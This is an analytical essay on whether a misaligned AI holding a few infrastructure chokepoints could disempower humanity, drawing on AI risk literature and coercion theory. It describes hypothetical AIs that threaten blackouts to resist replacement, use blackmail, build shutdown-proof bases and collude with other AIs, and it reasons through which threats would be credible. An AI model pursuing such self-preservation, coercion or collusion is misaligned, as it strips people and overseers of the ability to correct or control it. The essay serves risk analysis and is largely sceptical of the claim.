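# Whether Control of a Few Critical Chokepoints Would Be Enough for a Misaligned AI to Disempower Humanity

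## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some people argue that a misaligned AI could disempower humanity by controlling a few critical chokepoints, without ruling the world or killing everyone as in the best-known scenarios. Chokepoints are systems that almost everyone uses and almost no one could replace quickly, such as electricity grids, payment networks, telecommunications and the supply of advanced chips. Modern societies depend on a fairly small number of them. On this view, an AI that controlled a few could switch them off, or threaten to, and people would then be unable to act against it. Such an AI could do great damage, but it is harder to establish that its control would be enough to disempower humanity.

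Suppose that some years from now one AI system runs the software that most of the world's banks use to settle payments, and copies of it manage the telephone networks and balance the large electricity grids. Its developers decide to replace it. Because replacement would stop it from achieving its goals, it announces that it will shut off payments, phones and power if anyone tries. Parliaments still sit, the police still answer to ministers, and the AI has issued no laws and commands no army. But shops cannot restock without payments and engineers cannot organise a repair without phones, so nobody tries to replace it. Alternatively, somebody tries, the power goes out, and two weeks later technicians are running the grid by hand while banks settle payments from paper ledgers. The claim is that control of a few such systems would be enough to disempower humanity, which implies that people would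 not recover as they do in the second case.

### Misaligned AI, singletons and decisive strategic advantage

A misaligned AI is an AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same definition but also counts the intentions of society at large. An AI in charge of a payment network would be misaligned, even without malice, if it put keeping the network running ahead of obeying the network's owners. The usual argument for why a misaligned AI would seek control of chokepoints is that power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out this argument, which has many critics.

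The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, this agency has at least the power to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would qualify. It could also be a superintelligent machine that hardly anybody noticed from day to day. The AI in the story above has at best part of the first power, since its threat may deter people who would remove it, and it doesn't set taxes or draw borders.

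A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world if it chooses. This term also comes from Bostrom, in a 2014 book. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale found it too vague to test and redefined it as the unilateral ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than one's own while continuing one's own development. An AI that can black out cities cannot necessarily dictate what their inhabitants do next, so under Bostrom's definition the claim does not require a decisive strategic advantage. Under pimpale's definition, control of one chokepoint might itself provide that advantage. An AI that controlled the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, might be able to freeze every rival's technology that way. Control of payments or electricity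 would not obviously do the same.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, humans can lose control through enough disruption alone, without an AI or anyone else gaining it. A city without phones or electricity can't reliably achieve much, whoever is in charge of it.

Two other writers come close to the same conclusion, but their arguments support the claim less than they seem to. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are powerless next to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world, and that many competing AI systems could likewise disempower people just as one could. But humans have collectively taken over most of the planet, and in Carlsmith's worrying case misaligned systems drive most of the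 world's scientific and economic growth. An AI that controlled three chokepoints would have much less power than that. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, notes that an AI which turns on its creators may not want to take over the world, and may only want room to act on its own and fend off other AIs. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. But the survivors of a catastrophe can still govern themselves, so reaching this threshold does not establish disempowerment either.

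### Chokepoints and the people who hold them

A chokepoint is a system or supplier that many people depend on and cannot quickly replace, so that whoever controls it can cut them off. The holder is whoever controls it, whether a state, a firm or an AI.

The theory behind the term comes from the study of how states coerce each other. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) argues that global networks for money, information and goods tend to grow hubs, because newcomers join whoever already has the most connections, a service gains value as more people use it, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. Being better isn't enough for a rival to displace a hub, because many users would have to agree to switch together. The paper's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. Its founding banks wanted something faster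 than telegrams and did not intend to create a means of coercion. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

A state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state can have one ability without the other. In their account, the United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging when they agree, but on the internet the United States can watch without asking its allies and has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the removal of other states from the network. The claim about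 AI concerns the chokepoint effect. Watching might let an AI spot resistance early, but it would not cut off anyone's money or electricity.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition under which "an actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. An AI could be an actor in that sense. But Farrell and Newman argue that the power depends on legal or physical jurisdiction and the right institutions at home. An AI would have no jurisdiction, so it would need day-to-day control of the system, and the owners would have to be unable to take that control back. A bargaining advantage also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Even for states, the theory covers only the short to medium term, because rivals can develop alternatives. When Britain dominated the submarine telegraph cables before the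 First World War, for example, Germany began developing wireless. The theory also leaves out commodities that have many suppliers and no shared network.

How badly a cut-off hurts depends on two lengths of time. The buffer is how long stocks and backups can meet minimum needs after a supply stops. The workaround time is how long people need to restore or replace enough of that supply to meet minimum needs again. If a town has water for four days and its engineers need two days to rig up pumps, the cut-off is a nuisance. If they need three weeks, the town goes 17 days without enough water, and people die. So the claim requires the workaround time to be longer than the buffer in most places at once, and the holder to be able to keep it longer while people work on the problem. Farrell and Newman's theory is mostly relevant to workaround time, since it explains why replacing a hub is slow. Stocks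 have to be measured separately.

This is also why the claim is about "a few" chokepoints and not one. In a common-mode failure, several apparently separate systems fail at once because they share a component. An AI that ran the phones, the grid and the banks would be such a component. The crews who repair the grid need phones, and the phones need the grid, so each workaround takes longer than it would if only one system had failed.

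An AI that holds a chokepoint may never have to cut off supply, because threats may be enough. Deterrence uses threats to stop someone doing something, such as replacing the AI, while compellence uses them to make someone do something, such as building it ten more data centres. In theories of bargaining, what a threat can extract depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side is left with if bargaining fails. For people, that depends largely on their buffers and workarounds. For the AI, it depends on whether it needs the supply it is threatening to cut. A self-sufficient AI, one that can maintain itself and grow with no human labour, could withstand the collapse of the human economy. Any other AI that blacked out a grid would risk harming its own data centres and repair staff.

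### Three ways to lose power

The word "disempower" also needs defining. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts from the observation that one party can gain power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, but the cured patients can do more too. Anyone arguing that powerful AI would disempower people therefore has to say what people would lose, and Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss.

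Domination is the case where AI has illegitimate power to make humans do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to being told how to train and where to play, and they benefit from it. An AI that extracted labour from people by force would be dominating them. Bales notes that on one view, having this ability counts as domination even if the AI never uses it, but focuses on cases where the AI does. This difference matters in practice for chokepoints, because an AI could spend years able to shut one down without revealing it.

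Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to get food and shelter and build a decent life. The paper's example is an AI with an insatiable goal that takes nearly all resources, leaving humans too little to live on. It gives no orders and may not care what humans do.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. Bales imagines a case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say.

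Control of a single chokepoint can cause one of these losses without the other two. If an AI threatens to halt payments and a government drops its plan to replace the AI, that is domination on one question, but nobody goes hungry and voters still decide about schools and wars. If an AI shuts down a grid and demands nothing, people may starve, which is incapacitation, but they are not obeying anyone and the survivors can decide what to rebuild. If an AI holds the world's compute and chooses which research runs on it, everyone can still eat and no one takes orders, but humans no longer control the direction of technology. So evidence about one loss can't substitute for evidence about another. Empty shops after a blackout, for example, are evidence of incapacitation, but they don't show whether people would obey an AI.

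Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. Part of the reason is that an AI would have cause to dominate people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. Force must also work better than trade, and it invites retaliation, including from AI systems that humans still control. Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement mostly depend on AI systems having goals so broad that no quantity of resources would satisfy them.

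This is a difficulty for the chokepoint claim, which says that modest means could produce a radical outcome. A possible reply is that Bales is mostly concerned with AIs that seize resources or put people to work, and withholding a supply takes less power than either, at least at first. But withholding it for years, while billions of people try to get it back, might take about as much.

The right timescale is years, because the outcome in question is extreme. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the fifth is that AI power-seeking will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" ("~" means "roughly"). The fourth requires only misaligned power-seeking with a high impact, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. A long failure of payments or electricity could do that much damage and still fall far short of the fifth premise, since outages end and few of them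 reach everyone. Carlsmith considers the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it far from trivial. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI has held a chokepoint against the will of its owners, so nobody has observed what would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at levels sufficient to do so, and reported that experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise described the evidence as being about component capabilities, not full loss of control. Such judgements go out of date quickly. The literature review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control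 from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), from October, found several works with threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how loss of control might happen.

The remaining evidence concerns parts of the claim. Bargaining theory deals with threats. Blackouts, food and fuel stocks, and models of cascading failure provide evidence about buffers and workarounds. Government internet shutdowns are natural experiments, meaning events outside researchers' control that let them compare affected and unaffected people or places. Sanctions, blockades, exclusion from payment systems and chip export controls involve a holder acting on purpose, but the holder is always human. Tests of AI systems, and studies of how people use them, involve the AI but no captured chokepoint. A particular weakness of evidence from accidents is that no adversary is working to prevent recovery. Carlsmith gives the example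 of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

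## The argument that a few chokepoints would be enough

The chokepoint claim assumes an AI that works to prevent recovery, and it assumes several other things as well. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Most people depend on a few systems for things they cannot do without.
2. A misaligned AI could come to control several of those systems.
3. People could not replace the systems before their buffers ran out.
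4. The AI could keep control for as long as it needed without having to govern anyone.

If all four are true, people must either do what the AI allows or go without necessities, and the AI never needs an army or a tax office. The conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about catastrophe arguments in general. It describes a chain from the first harm to its spread, failed intervention, failed recovery and finally permanent loss, and argues that each link needs its own evidence. Evidence of severe disruption supports only the early links.

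### How an AI might come to hold a chokepoint

The dependence premise is the least controversial. In 2024 a faulty software update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies, small businesses and government offices around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Ortutay's article followed a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sceptics replied that the agents that had recently gone astray were pursuing goals that humans had set. Even if Amodei is right about the timing, he warned of damage in the billions of dollars, well short of the trillion that Carlsmith used to mark a high-impact failure, though Amodei expected the scale to grow with more powerful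 AI.

An AI might gain control of chokepoints without breaking in. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before they build superintelligence), argues that people will willingly hand over the power grid, the financial system and the internet. It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other trades on whatever the AI recommends. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the firm that doesn't check can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and it earns far more money. If the same pressure applies to grids and banks, the owners of many of them will end up putting the most capable AI in charge.

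MIRI's essay also argues that removing the AI once it is in place would be politically close to impossible. Its example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The example is weaker than it looks, because leaving the power on endangered nobody. The essay concedes this but replies that people act together against a danger only if they all believe in it, and organised opposition can prevent that.

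That reply is strongest if the AI makes no threats. Once an AI threatens to black out a country, everyone there knows the danger is real. Using its control openly could unite people against it, so it's not obvious that the AI could do this and still be popular and hard to remove.

Governments are another obstacle. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), considers a related case, in which a small group seizes control of the future using AI systems that reliably obey it. The post estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control, but only about 8% for routes that involve the head of an AI company alone, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These are mostly gut estimates about human holders of power. Still, an AI that gathered chokepoints in plain view would face the same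 governments and would have no legal standing against them.

### A narrow version and a broad version

Control of a few chokepoints could be "enough" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the AI only has to stop humans from building another AI that could challenge it. It takes control of compute and leaves farms, shops and parliaments alone, so people are disenfranchised. In the broad sense, the AI withholds what people need to live, or threatens to, and so incapacitates or dominates them.

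The mechanism of the narrow version comes from a proposal for what an obedient AI should do. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that if the leading developers held back, they would only delay the danger, because GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He says that two years after the leading developer can build something capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, whoever gets there first therefore has to use their AI to do something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, which he calls a "pivotal act". The usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he doesn't advocate but offers as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take.

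Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once used "pivotal" for disasters too, but by late 2021 they had reserved it for good outcomes. A misaligned AI that destroyed the world's chips to protect itself would therefore be using the mechanism of a pivotal act for the opposite purpose. Arbital explains why a delay wouldn't count by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important, but a joker that permanently keeps the aces from coming up changes everything. The narrow version of the chokepoint argument needs an action with that kind of permanent effect.

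Yudkowsky's own reasoning counts against the idea that the narrow version would be easy. *AGI Ruin* argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything that reliably stops every other developer takes a great deal of power. In the GPU example, nanomachines have to find chips all over the Earth, and an AI that could build and direct such machines would hardly need chokepoints. Holding the few factories that make advanced chips would take less power, but it would leave all the existing chips in other people's hands, and those are already good enough to train strong AI systems.

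### Karnofsky's larger claim

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues for much more than either version. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. He supposes that around 2036 someone develops an AI that can do roughly anything a human can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and multiply into the billions.

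Humans could still try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky argues that the AIs would acquire property where they are safe from shutdown, perhaps through human allies who rent it for them. From this "AI headquarters" they could develop bioweapons, build military robots, or infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable most other people's equipment. Only the infiltration resembles control of chokepoints, and Karnofsky presents it as one of several ways to win a war. The calculation about numbers supports the claim that the AIs would win overall, but it doesn't show that infiltration alone would be enough.

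The stage before the war is closer to the chokepoint claim. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs' headquarters could develop enough destructive potential to make humans hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. An AI with that deterrent would be safe from removal without governing anyone. But those small countries haven't disempowered everyone else, and in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs keep building until they can go on the offensive. Karnofsky also calls civilisation "pretty robust", because it went through world wars and enormous social changes without seeming to come very close to collapse. That history is a reason to doubt that a few months of interrupted supplies would destroy it.

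### Petrograd and the Portuguese forts

Two historical episodes look like better precedents, since in each a small group got its way by holding a few important places. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, a disciplined party with several rivals, seized the telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings of Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Their rivals needed the same phones and railways to organise a response, and failed to do so in time. This matches the mechanism in the chokepoint argument quite well, because the Bolsheviks gained an advantage in coordination out of proportion to their numbers.

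The parallel ends about a week later. The Bolsheviks had taken the exchanges to govern, and they immediately began issuing decrees. They then had to raise an army, fight a civil war that lasted into the 1920s, and run a state that requisitioned grain and policed its opponents. Control of the exchanges was enough to take the capital but not to hold the country. A group that held the exchanges but declined to govern would have had nothing to fall back on when its opponents regrouped.

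Portugal in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries is a closer fit, because its captains often won concessions from states they did not try to rule. It was a small and relatively poor kingdom, with somewhat better ships, cannon and navigation than its rivals in the Indian Ocean. From fortified trading posts on the coasts of Africa, India and Southeast Asia, it forced much larger states to grant monopolies and favourable terms of trade. But the large inland states kept their armies, taxes and harvests, since few of their subjects needed seaborne goods to survive. Merchants also evaded Portuguese control. Portugal never captured Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and by the middle of the sixteenth century a good deal of pepper was again reaching Egypt by that route. In Bales's terms, Portugal's domination covered only one subject, trade, and even there it was incomplete.

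The later history of the British East India Company suggests that those who control a chokepoint find it hard to stop there. The Company began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and eventually ruled large parts of India. An AI would have no shareholders to pay, so it might not have the same incentive to collect revenue. But the Company expanded partly to protect its commercial privileges, and an AI would also have to protect its control of a grid. These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the small groups that succeeded.

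### Objections

The strongest objection is that people would rebuild. If an AI destroyed the world's advanced chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and start building new factories, much as China has tried to build up its own chip industry under American export controls. Engineers would meanwhile train AI on ordinary processors, link many small machines together, or design chips that the AI didn't recognise as a threat. To prevent this permanently, the AI would have to watch people everywhere and stop them whenever they tried, and it would face strong resistance if it didn't explain why. If it had to suppress people in this way, the premise that it need not govern anyone looks false.

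A defender can reply that the AI wouldn't have to suppress everybody. Very few firms can make advanced chips, and few organisations can train a leading AI, so watching them would take far less effort than ruling eight billion people. I think this is right about the effort, but it gives up part of the claim, because the AI would then be a world government with a single law. It would have the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy, which is the first half of Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

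Another reply is that the AI may only need time. If it improves itself or builds its own factories while humans are re-equipping, a two-year delay could serve it as well as a permanent stop. That may be true, but control of the chokepoint would then be a step towards a takeover, whose success would depend on what the AI builds in the meantime.

Military force is another difficulty for the argument. Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler argues that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of this equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. US forces have more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is physically secured, needs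 people to operate it and has no internet connection.

Steckler is arguing against scenarios in which AI overthrows governments by force, and the chokepoint claim doesn't require that. Soldiers could guard food depots, deliver supplies and storm a data centre, but they can't make a payment network run again by capturing the building. The objection does establish that governments would keep the means to retake physical sites and keep order while engineers worked, which shortens workaround times. But Steckler also lists, among the ways an AI might prevail, threats that persuade political or military leaders to order their forces to stand down, and working military equipment wouldn't help in that case.

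The situation could change if armed forces themselves come to depend on AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that they will, because a country whose rivals have AI-run militaries will need one to protect itself. If one company then pulls far ahead, police and armed forces might have to rely entirely on its systems. Steckler replies that armed forces change slowly. Some US cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. These examples are good evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about a period in which a country believes it will lose a war unless it changes.

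Some also doubt that any single AI could pull so far ahead. Wealth among individuals, revenue among firms and power among nations are all very unequal, yet one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. If AI systems follow the same pattern, no single one will dominate. This objection is weaker against chokepoints than against world conquest, because hubs such as SWIFT already handle nearly all the traffic of their kind. A stronger version is that other AI systems would still be working for people and could help them find substitutes for the chokepoints faster. That version fails if the AIs side with one another. Cotra thinks that misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

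War also destroys things that both sides could have used and might end in defeat, so an AI could do better by trading with people and growing rich under the law. An AI has less to gain from beating humans who are weak enough to beat easily. However, even weak humans are an indirect threat because they can build new AIs with different goals. An AI that plans on a very long horizon may consider decades of war damage a minor loss. And if it expects its lead to be temporary, it has a reason to act before losing it.

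The balance of these considerations depends on how strong the AI is. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could get by cooperating. An AI that holds three chokepoints and little else would face this trade-off, so the classic arguments don't necessarily apply to it.

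### A test for any chokepoint

How much power a chokepoint gives its holder depends on how many people it reaches, whether their reserves would run out before they could find a workaround, whether the holder can keep control while people try to retake or replace the chokepoint, and whether the holder can do without whatever it cuts off.

Invented figures can illustrate the timing. Suppose a country has enough food in its shops, warehouses and kitchens for 10 days of normal eating, and that people can get by on half rations. If an AI stops all deliveries, the stock lasts 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 days. If farmers, hauliers and officials organise substitute deliveries by day 15, they arrive five days before the food runs out. If the AI can delay those substitutes until day 60, the country goes 60 − 20 = 40 days with neither stocks nor deliveries, and a great many people die.

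The result depends heavily on how complete the cut-off is. If a quarter of normal deliveries still get through, people on half rations draw down the stock by only a quarter of a normal day's food each day, so it lasts 40 days and the gap shrinks to 20. If half of normal deliveries get through, half rations never run out. But the outcome could also be worse than the average of 10 days suggests, because half the households might have food for 20 days and the other half none. The households without food would go hungry on the first day unless their neighbours shared, and sharing is harder to organise without phones.

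In this example the AI's power comes almost entirely from the 45 days between day 15 and day 60. During that time it has to obstruct lorry drivers, farmers and local officials in thousands of places at once, many of whom can work with paper and cash. Even if it succeeds, the gap closes on day 60. To disempower the country permanently, the AI must either keep obstructing them after day 60 or use that time to gain something that people can't take back, such as control of the armed forces.

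An AI that cut off essential supplies would also have to survive the effects itself. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. An AI that starved the people who run its power stations would have a milder form of the same problem.

In the narrow version, the chokepoint has to reach only the people who could build a rival AI, which makes it easier to hold. But people can survive without new chips, so there is no deadline after which they have lost. They could spend ten years on a workaround, and the AI would have to stop them the whole time. The AI also needs chips to run, so it must keep its own supply while denying chips to everybody else.

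## Bargaining theory on threats and mutual dependence

An AI that held a chokepoint might threaten to cut off supplies without ever doing it, so the chokepoint claim depends heavily on whether such threats would work. Most of the relevant theory comes from studies of how states coerce each other.

### Making people act is harder than stopping them

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, introduced the term "compellence" and used cars to explain how it differs from deterrence. A driver who parks across a road deters others from passing without doing anything more, since the decision to crash is theirs. Compelling the parked car to move is harder, because another driver must approach too fast to stop while leaving the parked driver just enough time to get out of the way.

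An AI that threatens to cut the power if anyone replaces it is like the parked car. It can wait indefinitely, and everyone understands what it forbids. If it demands ten more data centres, it has to specify where, how large and by when. People can't comply if the deadline is too short, but a long one gives them time to prepare workarounds, or to build slowly and argue about whether a half-finished data centre counts. When the deadline passes, the AI usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until people give in, so it must be able to bear the effects itself for that long.

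Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating than giving in to deterrence. A government that leaves an AI in place can say it never planned to replace it, but one that builds data centres on an AI's orders has visibly surrendered. Schelling observes that pressure can strengthen resistance for this reason. The people who suffer most from a threat may also not be the ones who decide whether to comply, and a country may not comply until its government changes.

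Some demands look like deterrence but have much of the difficulty of compellence. If developers have already begun replacing the AI, it has to make them stop what they are doing. The narrow version of the chokepoint claim has this problem too, because thousands of people are already working on AI that could become a rival. An order to halt that work is hard to enforce by threats, since the chokepoint holder can't easily tell who has obeyed. Schelling makes the same point about demands to end subversion, which is ill defined and hard to observe.

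Cutting off supplies avoids some of these difficulties. A blockade hurts hardly anyone on the first day, and it leaves the next decision with the other side. Schelling compares it to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity and waits for the tenant to leave. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

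This was a success for the holder of a chokepoint, but Truman asked for very little. France gave up one valley and kept its government, its army and its freedom to disagree with the Americans about everything else. The method also relies on the target having reserves. A halt to card payments might feel like a blockade while people still had cash and food at home, but a power cut can kill hospital patients within hours, and people would treat it as an attack.

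### Credibility and the promise to stop

A threat works only if people believe that the holder of a chokepoint would carry it out. Schelling's example comes from a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them, and the captive knows it. An AI that threatened to black out the region whose engineers maintain its data centres would have the same problem. It could more credibly threaten to black out a region it didn't need, or to cause a short outage that it could repeat.

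An AI would also have difficulty proving that it can cut the supply. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes the talks between Japan and Russia before their war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack but couldn't use these in the negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia counter it. An AI with hidden control of a grid would have a similar problem. Officials could dismiss its claims as a bluff, and a demonstration would show engineers which systems to isolate.

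A threat also needs a believable promise to stop if the victim complies. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling argues that the victim's pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. If people expect the blackout whatever they do, they gain nothing by obeying. With deterrence this promise is usually implicit, and each year without an attack makes it more believable. With compellence the victim has to believe that the holder won't follow one demand with another. A long record of keeping its word would help, but an AI that had just seized a payment network would be unlikely to have one. Human blackmailers have the same problem, and so would an AI that tried blackmail, as some models have done in tests.

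To make the promise believable, the AI would also need a punishment it could reverse. If it wrecked a grid's equipment, it would have nothing left to offer in return for obedience. But if it only switched the grid off, engineers could restore power as soon as they regained control. An AI that wants to bargain therefore has to leave people a faster way to recover than one that only wants to do damage.

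### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Even if the AI's promise is sincere and people know exactly how strong it is, they may still have reason to reject the promise. Fearon argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should always be some settlement they both prefer to it. One reason they can fail to reach a settlement is that a side whose power is growing can't commit itself not to use that power later.

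Invented figures can illustrate his model. Suppose control over everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90% of the year before, so that all years from now on are together worth 10. Humans have a 70% chance of beating the AI now but only a 20% chance from next year on. The winner takes everything permanently, and humans lose 1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. If they fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If they wait, the AI can at best let them have everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year it will offer only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 at today's value. Waiting is therefore worth 1.9, so humans should fight now.

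Both sides would do better if the AI promised to leave humans 65% every year and kept its promise. That would be worth 6.5 to humans and 3.5 to the AI, compared with at most 3 for the AI from a 30% chance of winning everything. But nobody could hold the AI to the promise next year. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger.

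The problem gets worse when the concession is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains this kind of conflict and wars that start because one side is growing stronger. A government might lose little by giving up ten data centres, but they would make an AI more capable and its next demand harder to refuse. It would be easier to appease an AI that asked for something that didn't add to its power, such as money to pay its electricity bills.

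Fearon also notes that a rising state can make its promises more believable by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. An AI could do the same by handing back control of a grid or accepting a limit on its chips that people could enforce. Doing so would make the AI less of a threat, so this approach wouldn't suit one that needed the chokepoint to protect itself.

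### Hostages on both sides

A blackout would also hurt an AI that relies on people to run its power plants and chip factories, so each side has some leverage over the other. Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses a simple bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* to study how long this dependence protects humans.

The model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and the AI, which gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them. The loss that humans could impose on the AI if bargaining failed is γ (gamma), as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

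A share x of resources gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had all resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To match that payoff once AI exists, they need sx = 1, or a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, s = 4 and humans need a quarter of the total.

An AI that doesn't care about humans at all keeps a share 1 − x at full productivity if it reaches a deal. If it refuses, it can produce θ alone but loses γ in the conflict. It therefore accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, so x must be less than 1 − θ + γ. For a fully independent AI, this limit is γ. With s = 4, such an AI would leave humans the quarter they need only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce (γ > 0.25). If they could destroy only a fifth, it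 would prefer conflict. An AI with θ = 0.5 would accept human shares of up to a half even if people couldn't harm it, provided that the share was large enough to sustain the labour and institutions it relied on.

Passing the threshold makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. With γ = 0.3, a fully independent AI would accept a human share of 0.28 but would prefer 0.05. The share people get depends on each side's bargaining power and on the human disagreement point. Mohseni uses δ (delta) for the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans would lose if bargaining failed. An AI's control of the grid would increase δ, and in the version of the model without γ, Mohseni proves that a larger δ never raises the agreed human share and can lower it. So an AI could benefit from controlling the grid for decades without causing a blackout, and people might agree to all the terms that left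 them poorer.

The human counter-threat also weakens as the AI grows, because γ is a fraction of the AI's potential output. If humans can do damage equal to 30% of that output today (γ = 0.3) and the AI's potential output grows tenfold, the same damage equals only 3% of it. Humans would have to be able to do ten times as much damage to keep γ at 0.3.

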